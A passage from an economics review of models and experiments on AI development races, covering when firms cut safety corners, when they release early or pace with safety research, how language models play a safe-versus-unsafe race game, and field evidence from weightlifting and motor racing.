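The worked comparison fixed rivals' progress in advance. Several models of AI competition instead let firms earn money and react to one another during the race, neither of which the racing-to-the-precipice model allows.

### A final prize and profits along the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with both kinds of reward. Two firms compete for a final prize, B, which takes W rounds of safe work to reach. They also divide a smaller benefit, b, in every round. Working safely costs c per round. Working unsafely costs nothing and makes a firm s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds to finish. But a firm that works unsafely in every round has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is proportionally lower if the firm works unsafely in only some rounds.

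If the firms divide b in proportion to their speeds, they earn the following amounts per round.

| Firm | Rival | Profit per round | Final prize, averaged per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | B/2W |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | sB/W |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | sB/2W |

An unsafe firm keeps its earnings only if it avoids a setback, so its expected payoff is 1 − p times the amount shown. The table omits the full model's inspectors, who sometimes catch an unsafe firm and cancel its earnings for that round.

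The length of the race determines which reward matters. Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5 and B at 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, B/W is 100, which is 25 times b, and the firms are in effect competing for a single prize. If it takes a million rounds, B/W is 0.01, and almost all of a firm's income comes from continuing profits. The two rewards are equal at 2,500 rounds. With a 60 percent chance of a setback, the payoffs per round are:

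| Firm | Rival | Race of 100 rounds | Race of 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 61 | 0.97 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 31 | 0.80 |

In the short race, a firm earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, though both firms would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe. In the long race, a firm earns more by being safe if its rival is safe, and by being unsafe if its rival is unsafe.

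Han and colleagues don't assume that firms work out their best choice. They simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something else. A strategy spreads in such a population if it earns more than the alternative against an even mix of the two. In a short race, where b hardly matters, safe players get B/2W from meeting a safe player and nothing from meeting an unsafe one. Unsafe players get sB/W and sB/2W, each multiplied by 1 − p. Safety therefore spreads only if

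p > 1 − 1/(3s)

which is 78 percent when s is 1.5. But the players would be better off if everyone were safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, copying leads players to a worse result than they could have had. Below 33 percent, unsafe work both spreads and pays the players better.

In a long race, safe players earn 1 per round and unsafe players earn 2(1 − p), where p is the risk of a setback, so players earn more by being unsafe if p is below 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator might sometimes want to encourage risk-taking in such a race. This conclusion depends on who a setback harms. In their main model, it harms only the firm that took the risk, and in an extension it also harms other firms in the race. If it harmed the public too, safety would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

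### Answering a rival in kind

Some of Han and colleagues' players use a conditional strategy, acting safely in the first round and then copying whatever their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, conditional players do no better against unsafe players than unconditionally safe players do, because one slow round at the start is enough to lose the whole prize. In a long race, one slow round barely lowers a player's total payoff. With a 60 percent chance of a setback, a conditional player facing an unsafe rival earns 0.6 in the first round, and from then on it earns about 0.8, the same as its rival. Against a safe player it earns 1. It therefore gets the benefits of mutual safety and is exploited for at most one round.

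Which safe strategy works best depends on how often inspectors catch unsafe players. Han and colleagues find that when inspectors seldom catch anyone, conditional players resist unsafe ones over a wider range of risks than players who are always safe do. Always playing safe works better when inspectors catch unsafe players often, presumably because a conditional player who copies an unsafe rival gets caught too.

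The model compares short races with long ones, and a short race is not the same as the end of a long one, so these results don't show that firms become less safe as a finish approaches. Two of the strategies never change, and conditional players change only in response to a rival, so no player can be safe for most of the race and unsafe in the last few rounds.

### Releasing early, or letting a rival find out

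Precaution can also mean waiting. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release an AI product now or one period later. Nobody knows whether the products are safe. An unsafe product causes an accident if released, and the firm withdraws it before the next period. A firm that waits can run a beta test, a limited trial that may miss a flaw in an unsafe product but never wrongly identifies a safe one as unsafe.

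If one firm releases early and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other firm arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data, switching costs and the usefulness of a good model in building the next one. The closer the early firm's share is to 100 percent, the more the race resembles a contest for a single prize.

Suppose a safe product earns $100 million per period for whoever has the whole market, and an accident costs the same. Two firms' products share an underlying technology, so either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55 percent. Beta tests always show whether a product is safe. Early release then loses $10 million on average in the first period and reveals nothing that a test wouldn't. If both firms wait, each expects $22.5 million. If both release early, each serves half the market, bears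 half the loss and expects $17.5 million. If only one releases early, the payoffs depend on the first mover's advantage.

| First mover's later market share | Payoff from releasing alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $17.0 million | $18.0 million | Both wait |
| 70% | $21.5 million | $13.5 million | Both wait, or both release |
| 80% | $26.0 million | $9.0 million | Both release |

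With an 80 percent share at stake, each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up $5 million worse off than if they had waited. With a 70 percent share, a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too, since releasing alone would earn it $21.5 million instead of $22.5 million. But if it expects its rival to release, it will release too, to avoid being left with $13.5 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Each firm's confidence that the other will wait is enough to prevent such a race.

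Firms are more likely to rush when their technology is similar. If the two products' flaws were independent, the chance that both are safe would fall from 45 to 20 percent. A firm that released early would then be less likely to face a competitor later, so the first mover's advantage would matter less. Even if moving first secured an 80 percent share, a firm would release early only if it expected its rival to do so.

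When tests are less reliable, firms may instead wait too long, even judged by their own profits. Suppose the chance that the products are unsafe is 60 percent, the first mover's share is 60 percent, and the chance that a test catches a flaw is 80 percent. Each firm expects $9.2 million if both wait and $10 million if both release. But a firm that releases alone expects only $4 million, while one that waits for its rival to release expects $16 million, because it learns from the rival's release whether the shared technology is safe. Each firm therefore waits for the other to test the technology on the public.

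Such a delay lowers the firms' combined profits, but free-riding can also protect outsiders, whose losses the firms ignore. Choi and colleagues show that if an accident would do enough damage to outsiders, society is best off when both firms wait, provided later payoffs don't count for much more than present ones.

The model has only two periods, so it can't show whether early release would recur with every product generation. It also assumes that a firm can undo its mistake by withdrawing the product, which wouldn't work after a disaster that ended the industry.

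### How far firms go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin* models such a disaster. Two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

Another month of development raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also risks a disaster that would wipe them out. The firm should continue while the percentage gain is larger than the chance of disaster. If the month adds 3 percent to profits and carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, the firm should continue. When the chance of disaster reaches 3 percent, it should stop. The size of the profits does not affect the decision, because the gain and the loss are both proportional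 to it.

How much a firm gains from continuing for another month depends on its rival's position. The paper calculates an upper bound on how far the leading firm will go by assuming that the firms are level and that each believes its rival is about to stop. That belief is too optimistic, since a rival that continued would win back some of the customers. The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

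In one of the paper's examples, development makes a firm's product more valuable at a rate of 0.3 a year, counting a unit of time as a year. A firm level with its rival also gains profits at a rate of 0.5 a year by taking customers from it, if the rival stands still. The hazard rate of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. Solving for the stopping points, and for the best date if the firms could commit to stopping together, gives:

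| Stopping point | Years of development | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common date for both firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

The common date is so early because two firms that advance together take no customers from each other. Their only real gain is the 0.3, and the hazard exceeds it after a year. In competition, each firm also counts the customers it hopes to take, so the race lasts at least 11 months longer, and perhaps two and a half years.

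Firms don't go past the ceiling because each can see when the other stops. Once a firm has reached the ceiling, it would rather stop than continue if its rival has stopped. So each firm knows that if it stops there, the other will stop too, and neither has a reason to go further.

Firms in the model can't change their speed, so they can't speed up at the end. Rivalry instead changes how long they keep going, and the danger is greatest in the final months because the hazard rises throughout.

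### Slow news and distrust

If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses customers to its rival, which keeps developing during the delay. The rival's continued development also prolongs the danger.

Another example in *Racing to Ruin* shows how much racing can cost a firm. Development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.5 a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate of disaster is 1 a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. For every $1 million a firm now earns a year, its future profits are worth $10 million if both firms stop at once, but only $1.18 million if both race until disaster strikes. If the firm stops alone and its rival never finds out, they are worth $0.74 million.

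With an average delay of one year, stopping first is worth $4.7 million, much more than racing. The two are worth the same when the average delay is 15 years. With longer delays, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which they stop. The limit is this long because the safe future is worth over eight times as much as the race, so even a small chance that the news arrives in time is worth taking. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the limit would be seven years.

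Faster news doesn't remove all delay, because each firm would still like the other to stop first, and both may hold out for a while. The paper shows that when news travels fast enough, the expected overrun past the ceiling is roughly proportional to the delay.

A firm may also worry that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If news takes two years on average in the same example, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

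- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may race forever or stop together at once.
- Above 17 percent, it pays a firm to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

These thresholds are low because racing is so bad in this example. A firm with less to gain from a joint stop would need more trust.

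When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can prevent firms from stopping together. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and both are considering stopping on a set date. Either firm could instead keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and faster news shortens that wait. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, firms prefer to wait for confirmation, so the joint stop fails. A firm does better by stopping first, without any agreement, only when the delay falls below about seven months.

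### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms change speed at any time and resume after a pause. It appeared in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress to give safety research time to catch up.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety research and institutions raise the safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is safe, at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may happen at any time, and a pause doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up. A firm's flow profit grows at a rate of α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks at a rate of β for each unit its rival adds.

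Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they pace, meaning they advance at speed g and stay exactly on it, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. With a discount rate of r, each dollar of current profit gives a firm a future worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race at full speed, profits grow at α − β, but disaster may cut them off. Let h be the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would do the same damage to the value of racing as the actual, possibly rising, danger. The future is then worth

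1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger than racing's, which requires

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together. With α at 2, β at 1, r at 3, g at one half and h at 0.9, as in one of the paper's examples, pacing gives up growth of 0.5 and avoids a hazard of 0.9. It is worth 0.40 per dollar of current profit, against 0.34 for racing. (A period here can be many years long.)

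This condition compares two outcomes that the firms would have to reach together, so it doesn't show what one firm should do if its rival races regardless. If such a firm slows to the threshold, its own contribution to profit growth falls from α to gα, and its rival keeps taking customers as before. The firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example, to avoid a hazard of 0.9, so it would do worse by slowing down alone, even though both firms would do better if they slowed down together.

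The paper's results for strategies that depend only on the current state follow these two numbers.

| Effective hazard in the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing from the threshold |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle range, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. Both firms prefer pacing except at the lower end of this range, but they may get stuck racing because each expects the other to race.

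Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing sacrifices less growth, and the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. An effective hazard of 0.9 would then rule out racing, provided the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

Firms also need to start pacing early. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, two evenly matched firms gain from a joint pause only if they are less than about 0.06 units above it. If they race from the threshold, they get that far in an eighth of a period. Beyond that distance, the lost growth and continued danger while safety catches up outweigh the benefit of pausing, so they keep racing.

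### Racing when the risk seems low

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, a firm can always earn more by racing than by pacing forever, whatever its rival does. If firms also discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium outcome from the threshold, even when strategies can depend on the whole history. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 5, so a discount rate of 3 isn't high enough.

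A hazard can be low by this standard and still be deadly. At a constant rate of 0.4 per period, the chance of disaster within five periods is 86 percent. Firms accept this risk because they expect profits to grow faster than the danger reduces them. In the model, firms know the hazard. In reality they would have to estimate it, and firms that mistook a hazard of 0.9 for one of 0.4 would race when pacing would serve them better.

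Perpetual racing, like chronic corner-cutting, has no final peak, but it differs in two ways. First, the gap between capability and safety widens in every period, so if the hazard rises with that gap, later products are more dangerous than earlier ones. Second, below the lower cutoff, a single owner running both firms at the same speed would also choose to race, so rivalry isn't the reason for racing there. If the public would prefer that the firms not race, that is because the owner ignores harm to outsiders. Rivalry can be what keeps the firms racing only in the middle range, where both would prefer that they both pace.

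### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's progress affects profits and danger only after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see that progress until then.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has built a lead it can keep. The longer the rival takes to respond, the larger the lead and the stronger the temptation to race in secret.

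If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, and the other numbers are as before, secret racing with a lag of L is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

per dollar of profit, compared with 0.40 for pacing. With no lag, it is worth 0.34, so there is nothing to gain from it. It becomes as valuable as pacing when the lag is about 0.6 periods, and with any longer lag the firms can't sustain restraint. Above the upper cutoff, where slowing down pays even against a rival that races, restraint survives any lag.

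The paper infers that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to a resident evaluator from METR, an organization that assesses advanced AI systems. This would help only if the evaluator's findings reached the rival promptly. It also wouldn't help if the hazard were below the lower cutoff, since firms would then race even if they could see each other's progress.

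### Why restraint needs a future

To sustain pacing, each firm can keep to the threshold as long as the other always has, and threaten to race forever after any departure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible if and only if it is worth at least as much as racing, because racing is the worst that either firm can credibly threaten. Nobody has to sign or enforce an agreement, but the firms must expect to keep interacting.

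A simpler, invented example shows how much depends on this. In every round, two firms each earn $10 million if both hold back and $7 million if both race. If only one races, it earns $14 million and the other earns $4 million. Suppose there is always a probability q that another round will follow. A firm that races gains $4 million now and loses $3 million in every later round, so it holds back if

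3q / (1 − q) ≥ 4

or if q is at least 57 percent.

If the firms know that the tenth round is the last, they will race in it, because restraint can no longer earn them future profits. Restraint in the ninth round then can't change what happens in the tenth, so they race in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The firms therefore race in all ten rounds. Klein and Leffler's sellers have no reason to stay honest before a known closing date for the same reason.

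A last sprint is possible if firms can respond to each other instantly instead of waiting for the next round. Suppose profits in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* stopped on a known date, and the hazard started at zero and rose in proportion to the distance above the threshold, as in the example with an effective hazard of 0.9. Two firms could then pace for most of the race. But over roughly the last 0.3 periods, both would earn more by racing, even if they trusted each other completely, because the danger would have little time to build up and they would have little future profit to lose.

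AI companies don't know when their last round will be, but they may come to believe that the next generation of models will settle the race. That belief has the same effect as a known ending. The threat of future retaliation stops working, and firms that had been holding back would start to race. This could happen even if the belief were wrong and the competition went on for years.

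## Laboratory experiments on races and risk-taking

Experimenters can offer people the same kinds of reward that firms compete for in these models, pay them according to their results and observe what they choose. In most experiments on innovation races, players decide only how much to spend on research. Domingos and Han's experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), also gave players a choice about safety.

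### A race with a safe and an unsafe choice

Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, because the game used the payoffs from Han and colleagues' model. After the fifth round and every later one, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

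Only winners risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

These rewards are close to those of a single-prize race. In nine rounds, a player could earn at most 21.6 points from the rounds themselves, about a fifth of the prize. A tiny lead was also enough to win the whole prize. If both players chose Safe in all nine rounds, each earned 59 points. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player won and could expect about 103 points when the maximum risk was 60 percent, or 99 points when it was 90 percent.

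Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble didn't predict how often they did so. The first result is less surprising because the higher risk only slightly reduced the reward for a single Unsafe choice.

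Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant. But South Africans made up 69 percent of the new group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference is not significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality and other characteristics.

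### Rivals, leads and first choices

After the predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. They hadn't planned these analyses, so the results are better treated as leads than as tests of a theory.

People tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had, and this was the clearest pattern. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's previous choice is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, this means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

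The type of regression that Domingos and Han preregistered gives a smaller coefficient, 0.282 (p = 0.057). Unlike the other regression, it allows each group of players its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. The stronger result may therefore come partly from pairs in which both players often chose Unsafe without reacting to each other.

The evidence for the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. The coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296, so players chose Unsafe less often when ahead and more often when behind. This result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it stops being significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. The coefficient also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and estimates for the remaining cases require adding the regression's other terms.

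| Choices in the previous round | Effect of each step of lead on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 |

After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. This may be because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who choose it often whatever their position. That would hide some of the effect of falling behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of position from players' general tendency to choose Unsafe.

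People who chose Unsafe in the first round chose it more often later. The coefficient on first-round choices is 0.291 and significant in the simplest regression that includes them, but 0.217 and not significant at the usual 5 percent level in the fullest one.

The experiment can't test for a last sprint, because players never knew which round would be the last. They knew the game couldn't end before the fifth round, so a jump in Unsafe choices in that round would suggest that people react when an ending becomes possible. From then on, however, every round had the same chance of being the last. Every player also had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

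### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

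Most of the models also played less varied games than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

Some language models responded much more strongly than people to the stated risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. An evolutionary model that Domingos and Han built for the game predicts a similar switch. At its main setting, it predicts that players will choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels, whereas people chose it 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The evolutionary model matches people's behaviour only when it includes a lot of random variation.

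The rival's last choice was the best predictor of a player's next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the size of the lead was the best predictor, and the rival's last choice mattered little. When Pham and colleagues gave some models instructions that described a company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points.

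It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22 percent of the time. That model wasn't one of the seven, which may understand the game better. These results describe how models play a game when prompted, and aren't evidence of how managers decide whether to delay a product.

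### Effort in races to a finish

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which players knew where the finish was but had no safety choice. The 94 participants ran 470 two-player races, each with a C$5 prize for the first player to collect 16 points. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 5 cents or two points for 20 cents. If both players bought points, each got an extra point free. Some races started from zero and others from eight points, and some players had a head start of two or four points.

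As in the models by Fudenberg and colleagues, players' progress did not depend on luck. In theory, tied players should buy two points every round. If one player is two or more points ahead, the follower should give up and the leader should buy only one point a round. The table shows the average number of points players bought.

| Position at the start of the round | Races starting 16 points from the finish | Races starting 8 points from the finish |
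|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As predicted, level players made the most effort and followers the least. But followers often carried on when, in theory, they should have quit. Carrying on rarely helped them, as players with a head start won about 95 percent of the time.

The results are weaker evidence on whether people speed up near the end. In theory, effort in this game depends only on the gap between the players. Average effort was higher in the shorter races, at 1.34 points a round compared with 1.19, but the difference depended on which races came first. In sessions that began with long races, effort was nearly the same in both kinds of race, at 1.35 and 1.38. In sessions that began with short races, it fell from 1.30 to 1.03 when players moved on to long ones. These figures also compare whole races of different lengths, so they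 don't show whether effort rose as players neared the finish.

An earlier experiment, run by Zizzo in 2002, fits the theory less well. It tested Harris and Vickers's main model, in which luck affects every stage. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, leaders invested no more than followers, and investment didn't change with the gap between them as the model predicts. Luck may be part of the reason, because a follower who might catch up by chance has less reason to quit.

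Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo whose results come closer to showing a last sprint. Players could choose their research spending jointly or compete. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than those who started at different points, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. An informal understanding between two firms about safety testing might break down in the same way, though Silipo's players were deciding about research spending.

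### Races with no final winner

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with many prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the game's parameters can determine whether firms keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. Players responded much less to these changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the game one player tended to become entrenched as the leader.

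The prediction of chronic corner-cutting assumes that competitive pressure keeps coming back. If a race that could go on indefinitely tends to settle on one leader, the pressure may fade after a few rounds. In an earlier version of their paper, Breitmoser and colleagues report that investment was highest when rivals were close. In Hörner's model, on which the experiment partly draws, effort can instead be highest when firms are further apart.

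The experiments in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) are the closest of these to a race for temporary profits. A player who was a step ahead earned 200 points per period and the follower earned nothing. Players who were level earned 100 points each in one version and nothing in a more competitive version. In each period, one player could buy a chance of moving up a step. A 30 percent chance cost 54 points and a 60 percent chance cost 216. Followers also got an extra 30 percentage points for free.

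In one experiment, 86 people played games with a fixed chance of ending after each period. When this chance was 10 percent, stronger competition raised tied players' average investment from about 28 to 38 percentage points. When it was 80 percent, their investment rose from about 21 to 27 points. Aghion and colleagues assigned the starting positions at random and used only first-round choices for this comparison, so the differences don't come from energetic players reaching certain positions. Followers invested less when competition was stronger, especially when the game was likely to end soon.

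These results support the step-by-step model. Players also invested less, rather than more, when they expected the game to end soon. When profits come from holding a lead, a player gains less by taking the lead just before the game ends.

A second experiment, with 118 people, lasted exactly 50 periods. Because no profits would follow the last period, a player level with a rival in the most competitive version would do best to buy only a 15 percent chance of success. A known end therefore gives players a reason to slow down in this kind of race, whereas it gives them a reason to hurry in a close race for one prize. The effect on safety is less clear, because a firm near the end of a continuing race also has less future business to lose in an accident.

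### Gambling for the top prize

Economists have also studied how much risk people choose to take under tournament pay, which rewards rank instead of absolute results. Domingos and Han cite several of these experiments, including Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010). They report that people often take more risk when it could improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner gets a larger share of the reward. The size of the effect depends on the rules, the player's sex, and whether the player won or lost earlier contests.

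The finding about how much goes to the winner is the most relevant to the difference between a single prize and smaller, repeated rewards. But players in these tournaments, like those in Domingos and Han's game, usually risk only their own pay, so the results are weak evidence that a firm would skip a test that protects its customers.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here compares one final prize with temporary profits while also giving players a choice about safety.

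| Experiment | Reward | End of the game | Safety choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingos and Han | Mostly one prize | Hidden | Yes |
| Kassab and Xie | One prize | Visible finish | No |
| Breitmoser and colleagues | Many prizes | No fixed end | No |
| Aghion and colleagues | Profits each period | Hidden, or after 50 periods | No |

An experimenter could fill this gap by adapting Domingos and Han's game. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the only round payoffs are those described here. In one group, the player ahead after the last round wins 100 points. In another, the player ahead in each round earns 10 points, or each player earns 5 if they are tied. The total prize is 100 points in both groups.

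The lead in the second group must also be temporary. If every step counted for the rest of the game, an Unsafe choice in the first round could earn extra points in all ten rounds, so players would have the most reason to choose Unsafe early. To prevent this, the experimenter could count only the steps from the latest three rounds. Choosing Unsafe to break a tie would then earn 5 extra points in each of three rounds, or 15 in all, if the rival kept choosing Safe.

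The risk should be the same in both groups. Each Unsafe choice could carry a 10 percent chance of an immediate accident that takes 100 points from the player's starting balance, an expected loss of 10 points. The accident could also cancel part of a donation to charity, so that the experiment measures whether people endanger others as well as themselves.

When players know which round is last, the two groups have different incentives in that round. For temporary profits, breaking a tie in the tenth round is worth only 5 points, less than the expected loss, so players should choose Safe. For the single prize, it is worth 50 points, so level players should choose Unsafe. Players competing for the prize who calculated fully would expect this and start cutting corners earlier. Real people might hold back together for most of the game and then stop holding back near the end, as Silipo's players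 did, which would be a last sprint. Chronic corner-cutting would show up as a similar rate of Unsafe choices in most rounds of the game with temporary profits.

Each kind of reward would need one version with a known end and one with a hidden end, because knowing the end may change behaviour whatever the reward. People in two more groups, one for each kind of ending, would play alone for a fixed payment, to show how often people choose Unsafe without a rival.

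An experimenter would need about 136 people in each of the six groups, or more than 800 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Domingos and Han's 10 and 60 percent groups. In Domingos and Han's experiment, 28 percent of recruits didn't finish. If the same share dropped out, the experimenter would have to recruit more than 1,100 people. Even this is probably too few, because the calculation treats players as independent, and people who play against each other influence each other's choices.

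## Field evidence from sport, science, banking and software

Athletes, scientists, banks and software companies have far more at stake than players in laboratory races, who risk small sums. It is also often fairly clear whether competitors in these fields are racing for one prize or for temporary profits. But researchers can seldom assign rivals or leads at random outside a laboratory, so the quality of the evidence depends on the comparisons they can find.

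### Weightlifters near the medals

In a weightlifting contest, each athlete gets three attempts at the snatch and then three at the clean and jerk. Only the heaviest successful lift of each kind counts towards the score. Athletes announce a weight before each attempt. A heavier bar offers a better score but a higher chance of failure, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete chose, whether or not the lift succeeds.

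Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 41,550 weightlifting attempts at Olympic Games and at World and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the weights each athlete announced as their rank changed during a competition, so differences in ability between athletes don't affect the result. Athletes in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. This extra risk shrank at lower ranks and disappeared somewhere between eleventh and fifteenth place. The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern across ranks, because a simpler method, which doesn't correct for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, puts the peak at only 0.9 kg.

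Medals seem to explain much of this pattern. Dropping from first place to second, or from third to fourth, raised announced weights more than any other one-place drop. Compared with when the rivals just ahead and just behind were both close, athletes chose about 1.2 kg more when only the rival ahead was close and about 1.2 kg less when only the rival behind was. An athlete in fifteenth place has almost no chance of a medal at any weight, so a gamble gains little. Weightlifters in that position stop gambling but stay in the competition, whereas followers in Liu's contest quit.

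Weightlifters took more risks and failed more often when the prizes were bigger. They announced heavier weights at the Olympics and World Championships than at the European Championships, particularly when they were low in the ranking. At the two bigger competitions, they were also about 13 percentage points less likely to succeed at a given weight.

The averages for each attempt give some idea of what happens as the contest nears its end.

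| Attempt | Average weight announced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Snatch, first | 122.4 kg | 73% |
| Snatch, second | 126.0 kg | 57% |
| Snatch, third | 128.0 kg | 40% |
| Clean and jerk, first | 150.6 kg | 81% |
| Clean and jerk, second | 154.8 kg | 56% |
| Clean and jerk, third | 156.8 kg | 32% |

The rules could explain some of the fall in the success rate from 81 to 32 percent. They push athletes towards their limit, because athletes must add at least 1 kg after a success and can't reduce the weight after a failure. The success rate also drops in the snatch, when half the contest is still to come. An athlete who already has a successful lift of that kind loses nothing by failing the third attempt. The averages are consistent with athletes taking more risk when they have little to lose, but they don't show that nearing the end of the contest increases risk-taking further.

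A failed lift affects only the athlete, and Genakos and Pagliero measure the risk of failing, not the risk of injury.

### Crashes on the racetrack

In motor racing, one driver's gamble can hurt another driver. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied crashes in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. They measured the pressure on each driver by counting the rivals close enough behind in the standings to take that driver's place. Drivers crashed more often when they had more such rivals, and the chance to overtake someone just above them mattered less.

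Weightlifters, by contrast, played safe when a rival was close behind, possibly because a lifter can protect a position with an easy lift, whereas a driver who slows down lets the car behind go past. So a leader's reaction to a close rival may depend on whether caution protects the lead. A firm that would lose its market if it spent a month on tests is more like the driver.

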